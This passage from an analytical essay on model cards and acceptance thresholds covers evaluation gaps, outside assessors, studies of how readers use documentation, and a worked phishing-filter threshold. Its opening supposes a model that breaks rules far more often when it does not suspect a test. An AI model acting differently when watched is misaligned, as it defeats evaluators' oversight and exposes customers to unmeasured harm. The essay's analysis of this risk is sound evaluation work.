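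An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 2% of cases when it suspects a test and in 20% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of test scenarios, testers will measure a violation rate of about 2.7%. If it suspects a test in only 10% of real tasks, it will break the rule in about 18% of them. A customer with a 5% limit would accept the model based on the test, then see violations at more than three times that limit.

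Nobody knows whether Mythos 5.2 behaves differently when it suspects a test. A model may say that it might be in a test and then act exactly as it would have otherwise. But an acceptance threshold is only as reliable as the measurement it applies to, so this uncertainty affects companies' unpublished internal limits as much as any limit a customer might set.

### Late and missing system cards

A system card written after a model's release can't help anyone decide whether to release it. OpenAI launched its research tool, Deep Research, on 2 February 2025 and published the system card on 25 February. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and its model card is dated 20 August. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1 and told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

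A company may finish testing, decide to release the model and then spend three weeks writing the card, so a late card doesn't prove that the tests were late. But users must rely on the company's decision during those weeks, which are often the busiest in a product's life. The GPT-4.1 case also shows that a company with a voluntary policy can decide which of its models need a report. The Foundation Model Transparency Index suggests that such delays and gaps were common in 2025.

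These gaps are further evidence that the companies have not made release depend on publishing a system card. If they had, none of the four products would have reached users when it did.

### Outside assessors

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outsiders see more of what happens before a system card appears. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

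In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These assessors could answer some of the questions that the Astra and Mythos decisions left open. With access like an employee's, they might see whether a company wrote down its limit before testing, how many scenarios a figure such as 3.1% is based on, and whether managers relaxed a standard as a launch date approached.

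The comparison with bank examiners is only partly accurate, however. Examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change its practices. Neither company appears to have given its assessors the power to stop a release, and both chose their assessors and agreed on the terms of access with them. If METR concluded that a model was too deceptive to release, it could tell the company and later the public, but the company would still decide whether to release it.

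## Does reading the document change what people buy or use?

The best evidence that model cards affect users comes from an experiment on Hugging Face. After new cards were added, downloads rose clearly for one batch of models but not for another. Studies of government buyers, analysts, patients and hospitals mostly record what people thought of a document, or whether they did their own tests.

### The download experiment

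In November 2022 Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 models on the Hugging Face Hub. The models were all among the 5,000 most downloaded, dated from 2021 or 2022, and previously had either no card or one of at most 100 words. A Hugging Face employee on the team wrote the new cards, which averaged about 600 words and took about 40 minutes each. The team compared the models' average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and the three weeks after adding the cards.

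Downloads can change for many reasons, so the team also followed 92 similar models whose pages they left alone. They used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the group that received cards. For example, if average weekly downloads rose from 1,000 to 1,300 (30%) for a model that received a new card and from 500 to 550 (10%) for one that didn't, the estimated effect of the card would be 20 percentage points.

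Liang and colleagues estimated this effect with a regression, which in simplified notation is:

Y = β₀ + β₁ · T + β₂ · P + β₃ · T · P

Here Y is a model's weekly downloads divided by its average before the experiment. T is 1 for models that received a card and 0 for the others, and P is 1 after the cards went up and 0 before. β₂ is the change in the comparison group (0.10 in the example), and β₃ is the extra change among the models with new cards (0.20). The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same proportion without the cards.

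The employee uploaded the cards in two batches, a week apart. The table gives the change in average weekly downloads, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Batch | Models with new cards | Comparison models |
|---|---|---|
| Week of 7 November (26 cards) | +2.2% (−1.5% to 5.9%) | +2.4% (0.5% to 4.4%) |
| Week of 14 November (16 cards) | +29.0% (10.6% to 47.5%) | No significant change |

In the later batch, a gap between the two groups at least this large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time if the cards had no effect. In the earlier batch, the models with new cards did no better than the others. The average rise across all 42 models was about 12%.

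Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the earlier batch, and that the small sample may explain why the batches differed. Both explanations are hard to accept. Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and any holiday effect would also have applied to the comparison models. The earlier batch was also the larger one, and its confidence interval makes a rise of more than 6% unlikely. The cards may have suited the later 16 models better, or something unrelated may have made a few of those models popular that month. A larger randomised study, which Liang and colleagues recommend, could help distinguish these possibilities.

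### Downloads and good decisions

Even if the cards did cause the later rise, download counts don't show whether or how widely a model is deployed. A student may download a model, try it once and delete it, while a company could download a model once and use it on millions of customers. A program that rebuilds an application every night may download the same model each time, and *Learning From the Best* points out that Hugging Face's counts include such automated requests.

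Some people may also have downloaded the models without reading the cards. A new card's labelled fields may have made a model appear in more filtered searches.

More use also doesn't mean that people are choosing better. Suppose the developer of the spam filter in the earlier example publishes a card stating that the filter wrongly flags 12% of genuine Spanish emails from first-time senders. A law firm with many Spanish-speaking clients should look for another filter, while a firm that receives only English email might choose this one with more confidence. The card would have improved both decisions without necessarily changing the total number of downloads. If a card revealed a serious fault that affected everyone, the best result would be fewer downloads.

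The new cards probably contained few findings of this kind, because in 40 minutes a writer can gather published information and add sample code but can hardly test a model on different groups of people.

*Learning From the Best*, a comparison of 66,909 models as they stood on 28 February 2026, suggests that popular models have longer cards. The top 10% by monthly downloads had a median card length of 451 words, against 234 for the bottom 80%. Their cards also had more code examples and more links to papers and source code. The comparison can't establish why. A long card may attract users, but developers also have more reason to document a model that many people already use.

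Developers of popular and unpopular models were almost equally likely to have entered test results in the card's structured fields. This measure misses results that appear only in the text or in a table. Still, it provides no evidence that people prefer models with published results, and the code examples suggest that many of them mainly want to get a model running.

### Local governments and the GovAI FactSheet

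A city buying an AI system usually chooses more deliberately than someone downloading one, and it can ask the vendor for documents first. The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments, publishes a form for this purpose called the FactSheet. It builds on model cards and IBM's document of the same name, and has 23 open-ended questions for vendors on subjects such as their product's data, testing and intended use. More than 300 public bodies have used it.

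For *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies, and graded 39 completed forms on a three-point scale. Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for, and 16 of the 39 forms earned the top grade for this.

Twenty-one forms contained no performance results. Eighteen of those listed a metric, such as the share of words a speech recogniser gets wrong, but no number. Vendors that did report a score often described their test data only as "internal" or "proprietary", and none of them had used a public dataset.

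One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". A city couldn't tell from this whether the test questions resembled the ones its residents ask.

The interviewees expected each agency to set its own threshold for "good enough", as readers of model cards do, but more than half of the forms contained no results to compare with that threshold. Both vendors and officials acknowledged that agencies may lack the expertise to interpret technical answers. Many agencies look instead for security and management certificates, which can show that a vendor runs its business carefully but not whether its model is accurate or biased.

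Officials also wanted different things from the form. One always thought about the training data because of the risks to women and people of colour. Another had no interest in the technology and only wanted to know "how does it solve the problem?"

Vendors often treated the form as advertising. The coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable registry, where a city may first learn of a product, and one vendor hoped to "maximize the eyeballs" on its entry. Another vendor answered the question about performance by reporting a 70% to 90% cut in the time needed to write a report. A department head would reasonably care about that, but the figure doesn't measure mistakes, which could increase even as staff write reports faster.

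The vendors left things out for understandable reasons. They feared that competitors could obtain their answers through public records laws, and one said of its methods, "that's our edge". Many had built their products on another company's model and didn't know what data that model was trained on. The coalition mainly checks whether a form is complete rather than whether the answers are accurate.

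Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that agencies shouldn't rely on the form to judge a product, and they recommend adding independent audits, pilots or tests. But they argue that the form is a good way to start a conversation with vendors. For example, one vendor wrote that it managed bias through "a mandatory human review process". An official could then ask who does the reviewing, how many cases they see and how often they overrule the system. One official described a vendor that gave an imperfect but honest answer because it trusted the agency not to use the form as a trap.

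This is a sensible way to use a weak document, but there is limited evidence that it leads to better purchases. Kuehnert and colleagues recruited some of their interviewees through the coalition and partnered with its leaders. They also didn't follow individual purchases, so they can't tell whether a conversation led any agency to change a contract or reject a product.

Moving the important answers into conversation also keeps them from the public. Residents and journalists can read a published form, but they won't hear what a vendor tells a purchasing officer in a meeting. Mitchell and colleagues wanted model cards to reach the people a model affects, and those people would learn the least this way.

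### Analysts reading a model card

A complete card is of little use to readers who misunderstand it. Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (*Interactive Model Cards*, 2022) interviewed 20 analysts who used machine learning at work but had no university training in it, and asked them to explore a Hugging Face card for a model that classifies text as positive or negative.

Almost half of the analysts couldn't correctly explain what the model did. Four thought it sorted text into categories but couldn't predict which ones, and one mistook the training dataset for the model. Three of those who explained it correctly were unsure. Part of the difficulty was that the model was adapted from another, so readers had to combine information from two cards.

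Crisan and colleagues then demonstrated a card they had designed. It began with a short summary in plainer language, and readers could type in sentences to see how the model classified them. They could also upload their own data and compare the model's performance on sentences that mentioned topics such as race, gender or military service. A warning appeared when a group had too few examples for a reliable result.

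Eighteen of the 20 analysts found the interactive card easier to understand, and 15 said they would use it in their daily work. But they had all seen the ordinary card first, so they had already spent time thinking about the model. They also gave their opinions to the people who had designed the interactive card. The study is better evidence that ordinary cards confuse people than that interactive ones lead to better choices.

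One of the analysts said they would open six or seven cards at once, mainly to rule out unsuitable models. Another said they would lose patience with a card after 30 or 40 seconds. A third became suspicious whenever a developer reported only one metric, since the developer might have picked the one that looked best.

Crisan and colleagues had earlier shown prototypes to ten specialists in subjects such as AI ethics and language technology. One specialist first thought that a model did well for a particular group, but changed their mind after noticing in the document how few examples the group contained.

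The ethical information had less effect. Only four of the 20 analysts thought the interactive card's sensitive test sentences might stimulate discussion. One "wouldn't worry too much" about ethics and safety, and another took "bias" to be a technical term unrelated to discrimination. The specialists found the ethical statements too vague. One wondered what the original card's description of its training data as "fairly neutral" was supposed to mean. Another dismissed such statements as a "cop-out" because they acknowledge some bias without specifying where it is.

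Two analysts objected to adding more practical guidance on ethics and safety, because it might give readers a false sense of security. A third said that relying on the card alone would be "a very quick way to lose your job". The study didn't measure whether the card made anyone overconfident, but a reader who sees a long section on risks may assume that the developer has dealt with them.

### Patients and performance figures

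A survey experiment shows more clearly how readers respond to a good or bad result. In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026) showed 340 American patients labels for an imaginary smartwatch app that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Each patient saw 16 pairs of labels and chose which device they would trust more and which they would rather use. The team varied eight items on the labels to estimate how much each one affected these choices.

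| Change to the label | Effect on trust | Effect on willingness to use |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions regulatory approval | +19.3 points | +13.3 points |
| Reports high accuracy instead of low | +16.6 points | +14.9 points |
| Mentions that a clinician checks the results | +15.5 points | +17.9 points |
| Mentions a benefit over usual care | +14.1 points | +15.6 points |
| Reports external instead of internal validation | +2.8 points | +3.6 points |

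The effects are percentage-point changes in the probability that a patient would choose the device. Patients clearly preferred the more accurate device, so a performance figure can influence a choice. The effect on willingness to use the device was 21.4 points among people who were good at reading health information and 7.7 points among the rest.

Participants hardly cared whether the developer had validated the device externally. This is worrying, because a device that performs well in the developer's own tests may do worse on patients elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues suggest that such details may be too abstract for most patients, and that participants may also have assumed somebody had done the basic checks. The instructions told them to imagine that their own health care provider had recommended the device.

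Regulatory approval mattered to patients about as much as accuracy. It is the item on the label closest to a statement that the device passed a test, and it means patients don't have to decide for themselves how many missed cases are too many. When patients rated single labels, those who saw that a regulator had approved the device were also less inclined to seek a second opinion. This trust is fine if the regulator examined the device closely, but it could be harmful if a patient mistakes a routine registration for approval.

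Nobody in the experiment used a real device, 78% of those who gave their education had at least a bachelor's degree, and the labels listed only two levels of accuracy. The results therefore can't show the error rate at which patients would refuse a device, which a developer would need to know to set an acceptance threshold for them.

A trial of chatbot warnings gives reason to be cautious about what people say they trust. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take the user's side. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong.

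The warning lowered people's trust in the chatbot slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations depending on the kind of trust. It had no clear effect on how strongly they believed they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends, though the confidence intervals were wide enough to include a small effect.

This trial shows that people can trust a system less and still be swayed by it. Likewise, the patients in Zhu and colleagues' survey who preferred one label to another might have behaved much the same way with either device. The trial doesn't show that model cards fail, because a banner above an emotional conversation is very different from a card that a buyer reads before choosing a product.

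### Clinicians

No trial has turned up that compares the decisions of clinicians who were given a model card with those of clinicians who were not, though one may exist. One reason may be that few clinicians have cards to read. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, a European interview study, reports that model cards are not yet widely used in clinical practice. It adds that clinicians have to make their own checks but lack the training, time and manufacturer information to do so.

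The Model Facts label has probably had more influence on regulators than on users. Its designers at Duke University first wrote one for Sepsis Watch, a model that warns of sepsis. According to DIHI's *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance*, the federal HTI-1 rule cited the label several times. The label seems to have helped shape the regulation before anyone had shown that it helps a nurse decide whether to act on an alert.

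Related research on clinicians gives reason to doubt that an accuracy figure would be enough to change people's decisions. In *Using Machine Learning to Predict the Duration of Atrial Fibrillation*, two groups of cardiologists improved their diagnoses by similar amounts. The researchers inferred that cardiologists tend to trust their own experience when they disagree with a model, and that knowing the model was more accurate may not have been enough to sway them. They suggest that explaining each prediction and giving a probability instead of a bare answer might help. A model card does neither, because it describes average performance over many patients.

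In another study, *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, clinicians tried out a model on various patient scenarios. They worked out how it operated and considered its risks and uncertainty before deciding whether to rely on it. They worried little about bias because the model had learned from the same data they used themselves.

People in this study were reassured to learn that the data came from the clinic, which a model card could have disclosed. This should have reassured them only partly, because although the data probably resembles the clinic's patients, the model may have learned to misjudge some groups if the staff had done so in the past.

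### Hospitals' own tests

Committees and managers, rather than individual clinicians, usually choose the software clinicians use. They could use a model card to compare products or decide what to test. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI, 2024) notes that buyers can use its model card during procurement.

Surveys have asked hospitals whether they test their models, but not whether a document prompted them to. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed a national survey of American hospitals. In 2024, 71% had predictive AI in their electronic health records, and the table covers only those hospitals.

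| Check in 2024 | Did it for at least some models | Did it for all or most models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% |
| Monitoring after introduction | 79% | 58% |

These rates are higher than the thin documentation of most models would suggest, and they may be too high. Only 51% of hospitals responded, and hospitals with something to report may have been more willing to answer. Usually one person, such as the chief information officer, answered for the whole hospital. For each check, between 15% and 21% of answers were "don't know", which suggests that in some hospitals the person who knew most about the software was unaware of any testing.

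Press reports of an analysis of the 2023 survey give lower testing rates. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that 61% of hospitals using predictive models had checked their accuracy on the hospital's own data, and 44% had checked for bias. Chang and colleagues give 80% and 73% for the same year when they count hospitals that tested at least some models, but 63% and 44% when they count only those that tested all or most. The press figures are close to the second pair, so the analysis probably used the stricter definition.

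Hospitals were more likely to do these tests if they had more money, belonged to a larger health system or had developed their own models, according to Healthcare Dive.

The 2024 survey can't show whether compulsory model cards made a difference, because hospitals answered it between April and September, before the HTI-1 deadline at the end of that year. The share of hospitals testing all or most of their models for bias had already risen from 44% to 57% in a year, so high rates of testing in later surveys may not be due to the rule.

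It is also unclear whether a better card would lead buyers to do more testing of their own or less. A committee that learns from the card that a vendor never tested its sepsis alert on children might run its own test before using the alert on a children's ward. Another committee might see a full page of good results and skip its own test.

About two-thirds of the hospitals had a committee or task force responsible for evaluating predictive AI, and about three-quarters made more than one group or person responsible. So most of the hospitals had someone whose job it would be to read a model card. But Chang and colleagues don't report what accuracy these evaluators required, how many models fell short, or what happened to those that did.

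### Refusals leave few traces

None of these studies found a case in which someone refused to deploy a model because of its model card, partly because such refusals leave little evidence. Hugging Face's download counts omit people who read a card and decided not to download the model. The GovAI registry contains vendors' forms but not agencies' decisions to reject those vendors. The hospital survey covered models in use, so it would miss a product that a committee had rejected after reading its documentation.

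Some readers may well reject models after reading their cards. The analyst who would open six or seven cards at once planned to reject most of the models, and a hospital committee can reject a model before it signs a contract. But no one has counted these refusals or checked whether the models that careful readers choose make fewer harmful mistakes than the ones they would have chosen without a card.

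Researchers also haven't measured how readers react when a number is missing. An official reading one of the 18 GovAI forms that name a metric without a result might ask the vendor for the figure, while a busier official might assume from the metric's name that the vendor had tested the product thoroughly, and approve the purchase.

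## What would a model card with acceptance thresholds look like?

Even after a vendor supplies a missing test result, an official still has to judge alone whether it is good enough. Several groups of researchers have proposed documents that would help. None is complete, but together they contain most of what a usable acceptance threshold needs.

### Declarations of conformity

Arnold and colleagues modelled IBM's FactSheet on the supplier's declaration of conformity, a written assurance that a product meets specified requirements. Under ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2004), the international standard for such declarations, the declaration should also make clear who is responsible for that assurance.

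American law, for example, requires car manufacturers to certify that a vehicle meets all the federal safety standards that apply to it, and to attach a permanent label with that certification, according to NIST's *The Use of Supplier’s Declaration of Conformity*. The manufacturer chooses where to test. The label can be short because the limits are in the safety standards, where anyone can look them up.

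A FactSheet contains many more answers than a car label, but the answers don't have to meet any requirements. One of its questions is whether there are "any performance guarantees/bounds". In Arnold and colleagues' sample FactSheet, which describes an imaginary fingerprint service for door locks, the supplier answers that group of questions with plans to retrain the model and gives no guarantee. In tests, the lock rejects 6% of the right fingerprints when it may accept at most 1% of wrong ones, and 12.4% when it may accept none. The supplier doesn't state which of these results would be acceptable at a call center or a bank, the two places that have used the service. It also lists a metric for a 0.1% limit on wrong fingerprints but gives no result.

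To work like the car label, this FactSheet would need a standard for fingerprint locks that fixed the type of sensor, the people to test and the highest acceptable rate of each error. According to a NIST presentation, the requirements behind a declaration can also come from procurement documents or voluntary programmes, so an international body wouldn't have to write them. A city could put its limits in a call for bids, and each vendor could declare that its lock met them. If the declaration was public, a competitor could challenge it.

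### Cards designed for certification

*Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (Brajovic, Wagner and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to adding an acceptance threshold to the model card itself. It draws on interviews with certification experts and proposes four cards, designed around the draft EU AI Act, for the use case, the data, the model and its operation. In the use case card, developers state the results they require before the system goes live. In the model card, they define the "minimum requirement for use in production" and justify it with reasons specific to the field, ideally with help from domain experts.

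Brajovic and colleagues fill in the cards for an imaginary manufacturer of carbon bicycle frames. A model examines photographs of each frame, and a worker rechecks any frame it flags. The manufacturer requires the model to find more than 99% of defective frames. It has 500 defective frames and keeps a fifth of its data for testing, so the test contains about 100 of them. The model finds them all, and the card records this as good enough for the model to be used.

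But a perfect score on 100 frames is weak evidence for a limit this strict. A model that missed 2% of defects would still find all 100 about 13% of the time. By the uncertainty rule explained below, the manufacturer would need at least 381 defective test frames, with no misses, to show that the miss rate was under 1%. The manufacturer writes "not assessed" in the cards' field for the model's uncertainty. It sensibly plans to check every frame by hand for the first year.

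*Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023) criticises the draft AI Act for requiring a huge volume of documentation without testable quality requirements. It calls for defining the cases the system will handle in use, setting a minimum performance that depends on the risk, and testing the system on independent random samples.

### Requirements and scores for datasets

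*Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues, including Margaret Mitchell, 2021) recommends writing a dataset's requirements before collecting any data. The idea comes from software engineering, where a team agrees on what a program must do before anyone writes it. The paper's template has a space for who should be represented in the data "and in what numbers", and a grid for the people who approve the requirements to sign.

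Someone later tests the dataset against each requirement, and ideally it either passes or fails. If the tester can't tell which, the requirement may have been too vague. Suppose a company had required a set of face photographs to include at least 500 people aged 20 or under. Labeled Faces in the Wild would fail, since it has about 208 at most. Without the requirement, that number would describe the dataset but not determine whether it was acceptable.

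The testing report also has a table that lists each untested requirement and why nobody tested it. Such a table would be useful in a model card, where a missing result can be hard to notice. Hutchinson and colleagues don't propose any numerical thresholds, however, and they warn that people may write requirements to fit a dataset they already have.

A more recent proposal sets numerical cut-offs, but mainly for the documentation. *AI Data Development* (Bahiru, Tibebu and Kakadiaris, 2025) scores a dataset from −1 to 1 in each of five areas, such as how its creators collected it. Scores below 0.39 are red, scores above 0.79 are green, and scores in between are yellow. Most points are for disclosure, such as naming the funder or describing the intended uses. A few depend on the data itself, including whether it has errors or missing values, but none depends on how well a model trained on the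 data performs.

Some of the scoring rules could discourage honesty. A dataset gets −1 if its owner reports missing information in some entries, but 0 if it is unclear whether anything is missing. It also gets −1 if it identifies subpopulations. That rule is meant to protect privacy, but developers need that information to report results by group. Labeled Faces in the Wild scored 0.77 for composition, just short of green, even though its faces are mostly white and mostly male. The balance between groups isn't scored, so a buyer who took a green label to mean good data could be misled.

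### Building one entry

Suppose the developer of the spam filter from earlier sections now sells small law firms a filter for phishing emails, which trick people into revealing passwords or sending money. The firms have English-speaking and Spanish-speaking clients. The developer wants to add one acceptance threshold to the filter's model card.

A model card with acceptance thresholds starts with the metric. A missed phishing email can cost a firm its clients' money, so the developer of a phishing filter chooses the false negative rate, measured at the decision threshold customers will use. A filter that flagged every email would have a false negative rate of zero, so the card also needs a limit on false positives at the same decision threshold.

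The developer next defines the test population by drawing emails at random from those that client firms received over six months, and has people sort them by hand. If it used only the phishing that staff had reported, the test would miss the most convincing messages. It lists the groups, English and Spanish, before looking at any results, so that it can't quietly drop one on which the model does badly.

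The developer then sets the limit at 10% and explains that the firms' existing filter misses about 15%. It also records how it will treat uncertainty, who chose the limit and when, and what it will do if the filter fails. Without that last item, a developer could report a failure and sell the filter anyway.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Use | Warning staff at small law firms about phishing |
| Metric | False negative rate at a decision threshold of 0.6 |
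| Test population | Random sample of emails that 40 client firms received from January to June 2026, none used in training |
| Groups | English, Spanish |
| Limit | Below 10% in each group; the existing filter misses about 15% |
| Uncertainty | The upper end of the 95% Wilson interval must be below the limit |
| Set by | The developer and three client firms, in December 2025 |
| If it fails | No sales for email in that language until a new version passes on new emails |

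### The rule for uncertainty

In the test, the filter misses 60 of 1,000 English phishing emails (6%) and 5 of 100 Spanish ones (5%). Both rates are well below 10%, but 100 emails are few enough for luck to matter. A Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a test result. If p is the measured rate and n is the number of phishing emails in the group, its upper end is

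(p + z²/2n + z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For the Spanish emails:

(0.05 + 0.0192 + 0.0468) / 1.0384 ≈ 0.112

The upper end is 11.2%, so the filter fails for Spanish. For English it is 7.6%, so the filter passes there, despite the higher measured rate. If the developer had instead tested 160 Spanish phishing emails and the filter had missed 8, the measured rate would again be 5%, but the result would be a pass:

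(0.05 + 0.0120 + 0.0358) / 1.0240 ≈ 0.096

The Wilson interval works better here than the simpler textbook interval, p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n), which has zero width when the filter misses nothing. Under the simpler formula, a filter could meet the threshold for a group that had only three emails by catching all three.

For a limit L, the Wilson rule is equivalent to requiring

p < L − 1.96 · √(L(1 − L)/n)

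This makes it easy to work out how many misses a group of a given size allows when the limit is 10%.

| Phishing emails in the group | Most misses allowed | Highest passing rate |
|---|---|---|
| 34 or fewer | Cannot pass | None |
| 35 | 0 | 0% |
| 100 | 4 | 4% |
| 160 | 8 | 5% |
| 400 | 28 | 7% |
| 1,000 | 81 | 8.1% |

A filter is more likely to fail the rule when a group has few test emails. If its true miss rate is 5%, it would pass a test on 100 emails only about 44% of the time, compared with 97% for a test on 400. Testing more groups also makes failure more likely. With ten groups of 400 emails each, the same filter would fail in at least one about a quarter of the time.

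A looser rule, requiring only a measured miss rate of 10% or less, would move the risk to users. A filter that really missed 12% of Spanish phishing would pass a test on 100 emails about one time in three, compared with less than 1% of the time under the Wilson rule. Spanish-speaking clients would have weaker protection simply because the developer had collected fewer of their emails.

The card can at least distinguish a bad result from an uncertain one. The interval for 5 misses in 100 runs from 2.2% to 11.2%, so the developer has shown neither that the filter is good enough for Spanish nor that it is too weak. The entry could read "not established". If 20 of the 100 had got through, the whole interval would be above 10%, and the entry should read "exceeds the limit". For very small groups, such as Spanish emails from first-time senders, publishing the interval without a limit may be more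 practical. Leaving the group out would be worse, because readers would have no reason to check it.

### Objections

Developers may tune a model until it passes, which is a serious problem even without cheating. A filter that truly misses 10% of phishing has about a 2% chance of passing a test on 100 emails by luck. If a developer tried 20 equally bad versions with independent results, the chance that at least one passed would be about 38%. Medical researchers seem to have done something similar to reach popular AUC values.

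The usual remedy is to keep the test data out of the developer's reach. Brajovic and colleagues advise developers to "lock" the test set until they have finished tuning. Having a customer or outside tester hold the emails, and draw new ones after each failure, would be safer still. The developer should also report how many times it has run the test. Arnold and colleagues propose that suppliers be able to add results to a FactSheet but never remove them, which would keep failures visible. These measures make tuning to the test harder but testing more expensive.

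Readers may also take a pass as proof that the model is safe everywhere. A hospital might buy the phishing filter because it "passed", even though the hospital's emails look nothing like a law firm's. The Partnership on AI warns that documentation can cause overconfidence if it ignores known flaws in the test data. Patients in the smartwatch survey gave regulatory approval about as much weight as accuracy, so this is a realistic worry.

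The entry only partly addresses this concern. It names the use, population and languages, so a careful reader at the hospital can see that the pass doesn't apply there, but others may notice only the word "passed". Developers could reduce this risk by never giving a model an overall pass and by printing the use next to every result, as in "passed for English email at small law firms". Readers could also misread a card that had no threshold.

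Limits and results also go out of date. Criminals change their phishing emails, and a 10% miss rate may look too high once a better filter exists. The Partnership on AI suggests tying updates to a metric or a date, whichever comes first. The developer could retest the filter after a year, or sooner if customers report more than a set number of missed emails. Hutchinson and colleagues' testing report includes a question about whether the requirements are still up to date, which would cover the limit as well as the result.

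However, monitoring needs a large enough sample to detect a problem. After the first year, the imaginary bicycle manufacturer plans to scan every hundredth carbon frame with an expensive but reliable X-ray method. It makes about 5,000 of these frames a year, and about 6% have been defective, so the 50 scans would include about three defective frames. Even if the model's miss rate rose from 1% to 10%, the scans would reveal a missed defect only about once every three years. An expiry date followed by a proper retest would be more reliable.

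The hardest objection to answer is the cost to small suppliers. A company with three employees needs as many Spanish phishing emails as a large one, and will find them harder to get. A declaration by the supplier should at least be cheaper than certification by an outsider. An OECD study of such declarations assumes this, and NIST mentions savings in time and money. But NIST warns that self-declaration may not be appropriate where it would compromise health or safety, so suppliers of the riskiest products would save the least.

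Buyers could share the cost of testing by building a common test set, as the members of the GovAI Coalition already share a form. A supplier that can't afford a test could write "none set" or "not established", which costs nothing and still informs buyers. Leaving out the threshold doesn't remove the cost of testing, because if the developer doesn't test the filter on Spanish emails, each of the 40 law firms must test it or take the risk.

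### Who should set the limit?

| Who | What they know | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | How the model works, where it has failed in tests, what further improvement would cost | The customer's base rate and costs; a reason to choose a strict limit |
| Deployer | Its own cases, the harm an error does there, what it would do without the model | Often statistical expertise and test data; a stake in harm that falls on others |
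| Regulator | Problems across many products; it can also punish or forbid | Detailed knowledge of each use; speed |
| Standards body | How to define metrics and test methods so that results are comparable | Knowledge of local costs; power to enforce a limit; speed |

Brajovic and colleagues' bicycle manufacturer both develops and deploys its model, so it knows what a broken frame would cost and can set its own limit. Setting a limit is harder when one company sells a model to another, because each has only part of the knowledge needed. One limit also may not suit every customer, as the expected-cost example of the two factories showed.

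It would make sense to divide the work among a standards body, the developer and the deployer. The standards body could define how to count missed phishing emails and how to draw the sample, so that different vendors' results could be compared. Agreement takes time, since an ISO standard needs approval from at least 75% of the national bodies that vote on it, but a measurement method should be easier to agree on than a universal limit. The developer would test the filter, publish the limit it set for its own release decision, and state whether the filter met it. The deployer would then apply its own limit.

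This division works poorly when errors mainly hurt people outside the contract. An employer that buys a hiring tool loses little when the tool rejects a good applicant, if enough other good ones remain. Patients have little say over which sepsis alert their hospital buys. In such cases a regulator has good reason to set a minimum, or at least to reject a threshold that the developer and deployer have made too lenient.

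For the phishing filter, a law firm and the developer can probably manage without a regulator, provided the card gives the counts as well as the verdict. A firm that accepts a miss rate of at most 8% could then see that the filter meets this stricter limit for English, where the upper end of the interval is 7.6%. For Spanish, even 8 misses in 160 would not be enough to show that the filter meets it.
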